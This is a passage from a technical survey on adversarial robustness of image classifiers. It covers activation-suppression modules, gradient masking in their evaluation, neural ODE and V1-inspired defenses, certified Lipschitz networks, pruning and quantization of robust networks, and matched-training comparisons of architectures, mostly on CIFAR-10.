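With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with k-WTA kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack Xiao's team tried, compared with 0% for ReLU. With PGD training, k-WTA kept 50.7% and ReLU kept 43.6%. The team also tested attacks generated using other networks, which need no gradients from the defended one. These were weaker than the direct attacks, which the team took as a sign that the robustness was real.

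Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transferred attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they cannot disprove a claim of about 50% robust accuracy. They first ran PGD for 400 steps on the released models. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations and followed that for 100 steps:

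| Training | ReLU, original tests | k-WTA, original tests | k-WTA, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| PGD | 43.6% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The module therefore made adversarial training almost useless. AutoAttack alone would have revealed much, but not all, of the problem. RobustBench lists a DenseNet-121 with k-WTA at 18.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.4% after extra restarts, mainly of the gradient-free Square Attack.

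Stochastic activation pruning also limits which units fire, keeping units at random but favouring those with large values. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-18 with this module had 46.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 20.0% when the attack averaged over the randomness.

### Suppressing whole channels

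Yang Bai's team proposed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), a module that does not rely on randomness. They had found that attacked images activate many channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate, and that adversarial training only partly corrects this. CAS averages each channel over the image and passes the averages to a small linear classifier. It then multiplies each channel by the classifier's weight for one class, which is the correct class during training and the classifier's predicted class at test time, when the label is unknown. Squeeze-and-excitation also rescales channels, but it does not use class labels.

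The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. NAttack searches for perturbations without using gradients, and the team ran it on 1,000 images.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.3% | 46.5% | 49.0% | 45.1% |
| PGD with CAS | 86.8% | 48.9% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| TRADES | 83.5% | 52.8% | 50.9% | 49.3% |
| TRADES with CAS | 85.8% | 56.0% | 67.2% | 79.4% |

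The 38-point gain under NAttack cannot be a gain in robustness. PGD fooled the same network on more than half of the images, so NAttack missed adversarial examples for about a third of them. Yang Bai's team explain that NAttack's objective is similar to that of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and that CAS blocks attacks of this kind. The PGD column is therefore the best guide in this table, and it shows gains of only 2 to 3 points.

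Those gains still need a test that targets the module's discontinuity, since all of its multipliers change at once when its predicted class changes. The team attacked the module's classifier together with the main one. It also tried the averaged attack that had broken k-WTA, but that attack was weaker than ordinary PGD against CAS, so withstanding it is little evidence of robustness.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, objected that nobody had shown that CAS suppresses the channels it is meant to suppress. Their own module uses a small network to make a first prediction, then measures how much each channel contributes to the classes with the highest scores. It turns these contributions, g, into multipliers, for example with

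$$m_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_i}}$$

so channels that count against the likely classes get a multiplier near zero. Using several classes instead of one helps when the first prediction is wrong. Yan and colleagues report a gain of 4 points for ResNet-18 under 100-step PGD. But when α is large, this function acts as a switch and saturates on both sides, so its gradients need the same scrutiny.

### Imitating the visual cortex

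VOneNet replaces the first layers of a convolutional network with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the cortex that processes vision. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the model's three steps. The image first passes through Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. The designers drew the filters' widths, directions and sizes at random from distributions measured in neurons. Next, 256 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to a stripe in a particular position, and 256 imitate complex cells, which are less sensitive to its exact position. Finally, the module adds noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in neurons. An ordinary trainable network then processes the result.

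The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the improvement in adversarial robustness remarkable. It also reports that removing the filters for fine stripes made the network less robust to attacks but more robust to blur. A fixed front end that only discarded fine detail would therefore be a poor defense, even though adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise.

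The random noise complicates testing because an attack that follows the gradient from a single pass may be following the noise. One check is to remove the noise, as the 2024 study did when it adapted VOneNet to Tiny ImageNet. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) tested V1-like networks on 15 types of image corruption at five strengths. Corruptions such as blur are not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, so doing well on them is no evidence of resistance to an adaptive attack.

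The survey also describes a network trained jointly on ImageNet and on recordings from macaque visual cortex. The biological constraint comes from the training data instead of a fixed layer, and the network reportedly gave more weight to the important parts of each image.

### Dynamics meant to be stable

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) turns a stack of residual blocks into a continuous process:

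$$\frac{dz}{dt}=f(z,t)$$

The features enter as z at time 0, and a numerical solver computes the module's output, z at a later time. A deep equilibrium model instead solves for a state that no longer changes, z* = f(z*, x), where x is the input. It behaves like an infinitely deep network that uses the same weights in every layer.

Neural ODEs are proposed as defenses in the hope that small disturbances will die out. Near a stable equilibrium, a small disturbance shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−λt), where the rate λ depends on f. With λ = 1, it falls to under 1% of its original size by t = 5. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work claiming that neural ODEs are inherently more robust than ordinary convolutional networks.

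But different classes need different outputs, so there must be boundaries between the regions that lead to different equilibria. An attack only has to push the features across one of these boundaries. The gradient shrinks by the same factor as the disturbance, so a very stable module also saturates. If an equilibrium model's solver stops before it reaches z*, a gradient formula that assumes an exact equilibrium also will not match the network's actual output.

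A 2021 defense added a stable neural ODE module to an adversarially trained WRN-70-16, apparently one with 66.6% robust accuracy. On RobustBench, the combined network reached 71.3% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.2% when the evaluation also included adversarial images made on the original WRN-70-16 without the module. The apparent gain of almost five points thus became a loss of more than two. The original network's gradients were more useful for finding the combined network's weaknesses than the combined network's own gradients.

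### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, from 2024, is a module that developers add after adversarial training. For each channel, it uses the mean μ and standard deviation s of the values before the activation function. Values close to the mean become equal to the mean, and the rest stay the same:

$$\operatorname{MeanSparse}(a)=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha s\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

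The rationale for the module is that small variations around the mean contribute little to clean accuracy but can help an attacker. However, the slope is zero inside this band around the mean, and the output jumps by αs at each edge.

It is also easy to approximate. The output never differs from the input by more than αs, so an attacker can treat the module as if it did nothing when computing gradients. RobustBench lists results from BPDA combined with the two PGD-based attacks in AutoAttack, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

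| Network and dataset | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The first column gives the lowest known accuracy of each original network. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack alone had given 42.67% for the original network, so MeanSparse appeared to add 2.1 points. Under the adaptive attack, all three networks were slightly less robust with MeanSparse than without it. The losses of 0.4 and 0.6 points are small enough that MeanSparse might be harmless in those two cases, but there is no sign of a benefit.

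This case is more worrying than k-WTA because nothing looked obviously wrong. Clean accuracy barely changed, the underlying networks were among the most robust available, and the gains were plausible. The architectural changes in earlier sections also typically add one or two points. AutoAttack alone cannot confirm a gain that small for a module with flat regions or jumps.

### Ensembles inside and outside one network

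Another defense from 2024 gave a network several randomly altered copies of each image at different resolutions and combined predictions from several of its layers. The reasoning was that a single perturbation could not easily fool every resolution and layer at once. A re-evaluation later that year found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions had masked the gradients. Standard adaptive attacks removed most of the claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

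Combining predictions does not always fail like this. MixedNUTS, also from 2024, combines a robust WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-152 to improve clean accuracy while giving up little robustness. On RobustBench, it has 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy is 70.1% under AutoAttack and 69.7% under its designers' adaptive attack. Its robustness comes from a network that was already adversarially trained, so it depends less on the combination itself. The drawback is that every image has to pass through two large networks.

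### Layers with a guaranteed bound

To qualify for RobustBench, a model should have generally nonzero gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop. Defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. RobustBench makes an exception for defenses with a provable guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on how well an attack performs.

The 1-Lipschitz networks of Prach and Lampert provide such a guarantee because none of their layers can enlarge a perturbation. If the image moves by a Euclidean distance ε, the list of logits therefore moves by at most ε. The worst case is that the correct logit falls and a wrong one rises by the same amount, which reduces the gap between them by √2ε. The prediction is therefore certain to stay correct if

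$$g_y(x)>\max_{c\ne y}g_c(x)+\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$$

where g_y is the correct logit. For the usual budget of 36/255, the correct logit needs a lead of 0.20. Checking this takes one pass through the network and no attack, so masked gradients cannot affect the result.

The same layers limit which features the network can use. Prach and Lampert found directions in image data that contain only a tiny share of the variance but still allow accurate classification. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot amplify the small differences along these directions as an ordinary network can, so it has to find larger differences between the classes, which are harder to learn from limited data.

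The usual guarantee also covers a much smaller perturbation than most of this literature uses. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7, which is 12 times the budget of 36/255. Guaranteeing a prediction at that distance would require a lead of about 2.5.

Guaranteeing robustness at the standard budget can lower accuracy. One example on RobustBench is a small convolutional network whose guarantee comes from a method other than 1-Lipschitz layers. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 44.7%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, less than half that of the best adversarially trained networks. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.2%, so even a perfect attack could lower the AutoAttack result by no more than 0.4 points.

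## Pruning and quantizing robust networks

Pruning compresses a network by removing weights, and quantization compresses it by storing numbers with fewer bits. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network with 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which speeds up the network only on hardware that can skip zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters and leaves a smaller ordinary network. Quantization to b bits allows 2ᵇ different values, so an 8-bit weight can take 256 values and uses a quarter of the memory of the usual 32-bit weight.

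Adversarial training needs more capacity than ordinary training, but the trained network may need far fewer weights to stay robust. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network from scratch with 75% of its weights missing. With ordinary training, it kept 92% of the full network's clean accuracy, but with adversarial training it kept only 74% of the full network's robust accuracy. When they instead removed 90% of the weights from a WRN-28-10 that was already robust, robust accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

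### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, tested this by pruning networks during adversarial training. Their method, based on an optimization technique called ADMM, keeps a pruned copy z of the weights θ and repeats three updates:

$$\theta\leftarrow\arg\min_\theta\ L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta-z+u\|^2,\qquad z\leftarrow\Pi(\theta+u),\qquad u\leftarrow u+\theta-z$$

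The first update trains the weights on attacked images while pulling them towards the pruned copy with strength ρ. The second makes a new copy by keeping the largest filters of θ + u and setting the rest to zero. The third adds the remaining difference between the weights and the copy to u, so the pull gets stronger for weights that continue to differ from the copy.

Ye's team removed the same share of filters from every layer. The pruned network therefore had exactly the same shape as a small dense network, which they trained from scratch for comparison. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD for versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

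| Width compared with ResNet-18 | Trained from scratch | Pruned from ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.2% / 38.0% |
| 1/8 | 71.2% / 42.5% | 71.8% / 42.9% |
| 1/4 | 77.4% / 45.0% | 78.9% / 47.2% |
| 1/2 | 77.3% / 47.3% | 81.8% / 48.0% |

Pruning did better at every width, by 0.4 to 3.6 points under PGD, though the smallest gains could be noise. The full ResNet-18 reached 49.3%, so size still mattered with pruning.

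On MNIST, the smallest network, which was the same size as that of Mądry and colleagues, also collapsed to a single label when trained from scratch. But pruning a network four times as wide down to this size gave 96.2% clean accuracy and 89.4% under PGD. The small network could therefore represent a robust classifier, but training it from scratch did not find one.

Better starting weights did not solve the problem. Ye and colleagues tried seven kinds of random initialization with three optimizers, and 19 of the 21 combinations stayed at 11.35% accuracy. They also tested the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a small part of a large network can train well alone if it keeps its original starting weights. For the two smallest MNIST networks, inheriting starting weights from a larger network worked in only one of seven cases.

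### How HYDRA chooses what to remove

The simplest way to prune a trained network is to remove its smallest weights. A small weight can still matter under attack, however, so HYDRA uses the adversarial loss to decide:

1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight a score, initially proportional to the weight itself.
3. For 20 epochs, keep only the weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, attack this pruned network with PGD, and adjust the scores to lower its loss. The weights themselves stay fixed.
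4. Remove the weights with the lowest scores permanently.
5. Train the remaining weights on attacked images for another 100 epochs.

Step 3 needs an approximation. A weight is either in or out, so a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing and the true gradient is zero. HYDRA replaces the missing derivative with 1, which gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial |s_i|}\approx\theta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial(\theta_i m_i)}$$

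where sᵢ is the score of weight θᵢ, and mᵢ is 1 if the network is using the weight and 0 if not. The right-hand side estimates how the loss would change if the network used more of that weight. Scores of inactive weights also change, so a weight can return if it would help against the attack.

Sehwag's team trained on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and tested with 50-step PGD. Before pruning, VGG-16 had 51.9% robust accuracy and WRN-28-4 had 57.2%. The results after pruning were:

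| Sparsity | VGG-16, sparse from the start | VGG-16, smallest weights removed | VGG-16, HYDRA | WRN-28-4, smallest weights removed | WRN-28-4, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| 95% | 42.3% | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| 99% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 36.1% | 47.3% |

HYDRA's advantage grows as fewer weights remain. Architecture matters too. At 95% sparsity, WRN-28-4 is 2.3 points more robust than the unpruned VGG-16, even though it has only about 0.3 million weights, one-fiftieth as many.

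HYDRA's success depends largely on the initial scores, and its search works best as a correction to pruning by weight size. With random initial scores, VGG-16 reached only about 45% at 90% sparsity, less than it reached when pruned by removing its smallest weights.

The robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. Under AutoAttack, the unpruned VGG-16 had 48.3% accuracy and the 95% sparse version had 44.8%, both nearly four points lower than under PGD.

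Compression reduced robust accuracy much more in two other tests. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and to 13.0% at 99%. Removing half the filters of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 cut its robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0%, a far larger loss than from removing 90% of its individual weights.

Sehwag and colleagues also ran the search on a VGG-16 that had only ordinary training and 0% robust accuracy. Removing half of its weights without further training raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. Choosing which weights to keep can evidently provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does.

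### Sparsity and robust overfitting

Removing weights also limits how closely a network can fit its training data, so it might reduce robust overfitting. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed two ways to train sparse networks from an early stage. One of them, Robust Bird, starts with ordinary training and notes which weights are smallest after each epoch. Once that set stops changing much, it removes those weights and trains the rest adversarially.

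Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random set of weights missing. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes some of the smallest remaining weights and restores an equal number of missing ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity, removing more weights when the gap between training and validation accuracy keeps widening and restoring more when the validation loss stops improving.

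The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Small dense" is a narrower network with as many weights as the sparse ones. Computation is per image, relative to the full network. The sparsity listed for Flying Bird+ is its starting value.

| Network | Sparsity or reduction | Computation | Best checkpoint | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 100% | 51.1% | 43.6% |
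| Small dense | 80% | 9% | 49.0% | 44.2% |
| Flying Bird+ | 80% | 16% | 51.7% | 47.5% |
| Small dense | 90% | 3% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Robust Bird | 90% | 15% | 49.1% | 46.6% |
| Flying Bird | 90% | 18% | 51.0% | 48.1% |
| Flying Bird+ | 90% | 9% | 50.9% | 49.3% |

Sparsity clearly reduces robust overfitting. Flying Bird+ raised final accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but its best checkpoint was at most 0.6 points better than the full network's. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the full network's best checkpoint was slightly better. Early stopping therefore removes nearly all of the accuracy gain, as it did for SiLU, but the sparse network is still smaller.

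The small dense networks also overfitted less, so lower capacity explains part of the effect. At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird beat the small dense network with the same number of weights by 4.2 points at the best checkpoint, but it needs almost six times as much computation. A fairer comparison is between Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity and the small dense network matched to 80% sparsity. Both need about 9% of the full network's computation, provided the hardware can skip the zeros in Flying Bird+. Flying Bird+ still leads by 1.8 points, with fewer weights.

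### Retesting pruning methods under one attack

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only nine had used AutoAttack in their original tests. They then ran the available code for 11 methods and tested every network with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table gives some of their results for unstructured pruning of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

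| Method | Before pruning | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| Flying Bird | – | 46.5% | 46.1% | 42.0% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Smallest weights removed, sparsity set by layer | – | 42.2% | 39.9% | 37.0% |
| Smallest weights removed | – | 39.7% | 37.6% | 30.0% |

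HARP learns scores as HYDRA does, but it also learns how much to prune from each layer. Flying Bird also lets sparsity differ between layers, and Piras and colleagues attribute both methods' success to this flexibility.

Pruning the same share of weights from every layer is a poor choice, probably because it leaves narrow layers with too few weights per channel. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and output channels has 36,864 weights. At 99% sparsity, it keeps about 369, or fewer than six per output channel. A layer with 512 input and output channels keeps about 46 per output channel at the same sparsity. Large late layers can therefore lose a greater share, which fits the earlier evidence that robust networks need less capacity in their last stage.

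The benchmark used the same attack for all methods, but their training differed. HARP started from a network that was 2.6 points more robust than HYDRA's. That difference could explain HARP's smaller lead at 90% sparsity, but not its 6.7-point lead at 99%. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later trained both methods with TRADES on the same schedule. HARP led by 1.3 points at 80% sparsity and by 6.1 at 99%, so how pruning is divided between layers matters most when few weights remain.

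At 99% sparsity, a low-compute rule for setting each layer's sparsity improved the simplest pruning method by seven points. This brought it close to Ye's method and ahead of several more complicated ones. Few of the surveyed papers had compared their methods with such a simple baseline.

Piras's team also report that the original PGD results were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than their own AutoAttack results. Pruning probably doesn't explain most of this difference, since AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of HYDRA's unpruned VGG-16 by a similar amount. The ranking of HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird also changed with the perturbation budget. HARP was the most robust at small budgets, Flying Bird near 8/255, and HYDRA at larger budgets.

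With learned scores, a tiny change near the cutoff can swap one weight for another. The 2025 work addresses this with S2AP, which shifts the scores in the direction that most raises the loss, then updates them using the gradient at that point. This favours choices of weights that still work when the scores change slightly. S2AP raised HARP's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 1.2 points and HYDRA's by 0.5 to 1.3. But it also perturbs the weights during the final training, which was already known to improve robustness, so the more stable choice of weights may not account for the whole gain.

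*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), which presents a method for networks that must handle several styles of image, reports that a network with 80% sparsity beat a dense one under FGSM and PGD at nearly every attack strength. This is weak evidence that sparsity itself protects a network, because the dense network had only ordinary training and gains under these two attacks could come from gradient masking.

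### Removing whole structures

Structured pruning is more useful on ordinary hardware, but most methods in the benchmark lost more robustness with it. At 90% sparsity, HARP fell from 45.4% to 41.6% when it removed whole filters instead of single weights. TwinRep did slightly better with filters, at 44.3% instead of 42.9%.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason for the usual loss of robustness. A layer is easy to compress when a few filters or directions carry most of its total weight, and those directions can amplify an attack. Suppose one weight matrix has 100 singular values of 1, so it stretches no direction, and a second has four singular values of 5 and the rest zero. The squared singular values sum to 100 in both cases, but the second matrix can make a perturbation five times larger.

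Their theorem bounds this effect for a fixed total weight, but training can change the total. Even so, the harm persisted under adversarial training in their experiments.

There is much less evidence on transformers. In 2024, Piras's team described the pruning of robust vision transformers as unexplored. The S2AP experiments include a small eight-layer vision transformer, but only at 20%, 40% and 60% sparsity, compared with 80% to 99% for convolutional networks. Discarding image tokens to shrink a vision-language model's input carries its own robustness risks, according to *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026).

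### How rounding changes a perturbation

Quantization rounds values, so one might expect it to erase small perturbations. Whether it does depends on how close a value is to a rounding threshold. Suppose a network rounds every activation to the nearest whole number, multiplies it by 1.6 in the next layer, and rounds again:

| | Original value | After rounding | After multiplying by 1.6 | After rounding again |
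|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, first case | 2.1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Attacked image, first case | 2.3 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Clean image, second case | 2.4 | 2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Attacked image, second case | 2.6 | 3 | 4.8 | 5 |

The perturbation is 0.2 in both cases. Rounding removes it in the first but turns it into a difference of 2 in the second. Without rounding, the difference after the multiplication would be only 0.32.

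Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured the same effect in a WRN-28-10 with ordinary training. Rounding activations to 3 bits reduced the difference between clean and attacked images after the first layer at attack budgets below about 3/255, but increased it at larger ones. Later layers amplified the difference further. With 5-bit activations, clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%, but accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 fell from 39.3% to 30.2%.

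### Defensive Quantization

Lin's team tried to keep perturbations small enough for rounding to absorb. They added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\big\|W_l^{\top}W_l-I\big\|^2$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, W_l is the weight matrix of layer l, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every singular value of W_l is 1, in which case the layer cannot enlarge a perturbation's Euclidean length.

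With β = 0.001, accuracy under the one-step attack rose to 49.1% at full precision and 51.8% with 5-bit activations. The penalty therefore accounts for 9.8 points of the gain over the original network, and rounding adds at most 2.7. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was only 4%, so the method could not replace adversarial training. When Lin and colleagues combined the method with PGD training and 1-bit activations, PGD accuracy rose from 44% to 50%, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of rounding.

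They also tested attacks made on another network and concluded that the method consistently helped, but their CIFAR-10 results are mixed. Under transferred PGD images at 8/255, accuracy fell from 64% to 50% without adversarial training and rose from 83% to 86% with PGD training. These tests came before AutoAttack, which would be a better check of the combined method.

### Why low-bit networks can look robust

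Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so attackers usually use BPDA to approximate it. BPDA works less well when other parts of the network also shrink the gradient.

Lin's team showed this with three ResNet-18 networks, all trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. One quantized network used tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs, and the other used ReLU6, which is ReLU with a maximum of 6:

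| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD on the network itself | PGD transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.5% | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.6% | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 79.0% | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The tanh network seems to gain 20 points under the direct attack, but the transferred attack fools it more often than the direct one does. An attacker with full access can also use the transferred images, so the network's true robust accuracy must be below 71.0%. The ReLU6 network gains nothing under the direct attack, and the transferred attack does not fool it more often.

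*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) reported that binary networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks. It warned, however, that unscaled versions could also mask gradients. A sum of 1,000 random products of +1 and −1 is typically around 32 in size, and logits that large can make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero.

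*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) later found that binary networks were more accurate than full-precision ones under PGD, even with 20 restarts, but that attacks without access to the binary networks' gradients were more effective. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) attributed the gradient masking to quantized activations. Networks with only their weights quantized showed no apparent gain in robustness.

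Moderate quantization is much less risky. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that compression can preserve robustness if the method takes robustness into account. Sehwag's team stored the weights of their pruned networks in 8 bits and lost less than half a point of clean or robust accuracy, even at 99% sparsity. Together, pruning to that level and quantizing shrink VGG-16's weights from about 61 megabytes to 0.15, though a sparse network also has to store the positions of the weights it keeps.

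## Do architectural gains survive matched training?

Most of the gains in robust accuracy from redesigned blocks, stages and activation functions on CIFAR-10 are between half a point and three points. Small changes to the training recipe can matter as much, so an architecture's lead is little evidence of a better design unless both architectures were trained equally well.

### What a fair comparison requires

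Some things have to be the same for both networks:

- the training images, including the number and quality of generated ones;
- the number of image presentations, or the total training compute;
- the type of loss, the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps in training;
- the size of the network, in parameters or in FLOPs per image;
- the test attack, the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the number of random seeds.

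Other settings need separate tuning because their best values depend on the architecture, so a shared value favours whichever network it was chosen for. These settings include the learning rate, the optimizer, weight decay, the TRADES weight β and the strength of augmentation. For example, wider networks tend to need a larger β, and AdamW, which suits transformers, made ResNet-50 collapse.

The tuning has to be fair too, since a network tuned over more trials will usually do better. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes two fair rules: giving every network the same number of trials, or the same computing time. The second takes less computation when network sizes differ greatly, but slow networks then get fewer trials.

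The WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.12 points across repeated runs. If other networks vary as little, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, so a gap below roughly 0.3 points could easily be noise.

Fully matched training takes a lot of compute. One epoch of Wang's WRN-70-16 recipe takes about 10 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, so 2,000 epochs take two weeks, or about 2,650 GPU-hours. Testing two designs at three weight decays with three seeds each would take 18 runs, or nearly 48,000 GPU-hours. This is probably why the largest networks in this field usually get a single run with borrowed settings.

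### How much small settings matter

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Training length ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, batch size from 32 to 256, and weight decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. They then varied such settings one at a time. The table shows the effect of weight decay with plain PGD training:

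| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, clean | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 46.43% | 86.21% | 47.58% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 48.72% | 86.73% | 49.03% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 52.19% | 86.97% | 53.26% |

Raising weight decay added almost six points of robust accuracy to each network. Doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, added at most 1.2 points. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point, so a researcher could not have told from it that the weight decay was too low.

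With low weight decay, the networks learned faster but overfitted earlier. Early stopping did not solve the problem. Even when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epoch 40 instead of epoch 100, before overfitting began, the networks with low weight decay were still less robust.

Weight decay can change which of two networks is more robust. In one set of TRADES runs, doubling the width lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.95 points at a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ but raised it by 0.59 points at 5 × 10⁻⁴.

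The best batch size depends on the data. Without generated images, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate cut WRN-34-10's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought accuracy back to 55.5%. With five million generated images, Wang and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 at a fixed learning rate instead increased WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.9% to 65.5%.

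Pang and colleagues also trained six architectures with the same recipe. Four of them, including ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, had AutoAttack accuracies between 48.5% and 48.7%. DenseNet-121 reached 51.6% and WRN-34-10 reached 52.2%. The range across all six is 3.7 points, which is smaller than the effect of weight decay on WRN-34-10.

### One redesign under several recipes

Peng and colleagues tested their redesigned networks with more recipes than most. Besides plain PGD training and TRADES, they used MART, a loss that gives special attention to misclassified images, and the diffusion-model recipe of Wang and colleagues. Each redesigned network has about as many parameters as the standard one. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10:

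| Network | Recipe | Standard | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Plain PGD | 49.97% | 50.94% | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 49.91% | 51.23% | 1.32 |
| ResNet-50 | MART | 47.17% | 49.19% | 2.02 |
| WRN-28-10 | Plain PGD | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WRN-28-10 | MART | 50.30% | 50.81% | 0.51 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
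| WRN-70-16 | Plain PGD | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

In the WRN-70-16 rows, the gain seems to fade as the recipe improves, but the other rows do not follow this pattern consistently. For WRN-28-10, the gain nearly disappears with TRADES but returns with a recipe that combines TRADES with generated images. For ResNet-50, the gain is larger with TRADES than with plain PGD training.

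Weak baselines explain part of this. Wang and colleagues had already trained the standard networks with one million generated images, the same batch size of 512 and the same 400 epochs, and their results were better in every case:

| Network and dataset | Standard, Peng and colleagues | Standard, Wang and colleagues | Redesigned | Gain over the first | Gain over the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
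| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 61.66% | 63.35% | 65.11% | 3.45 | 1.76 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 65.02% | 65.54% | 66.33% | 1.31 | 0.79 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 34.26% | 35.65% | 37.24% | 2.98 | 1.59 |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 37.77% | 38.69% | 38.73% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Against the stronger baselines, the gain for WRN-28-10 falls by about half, and the gain for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100 disappears.

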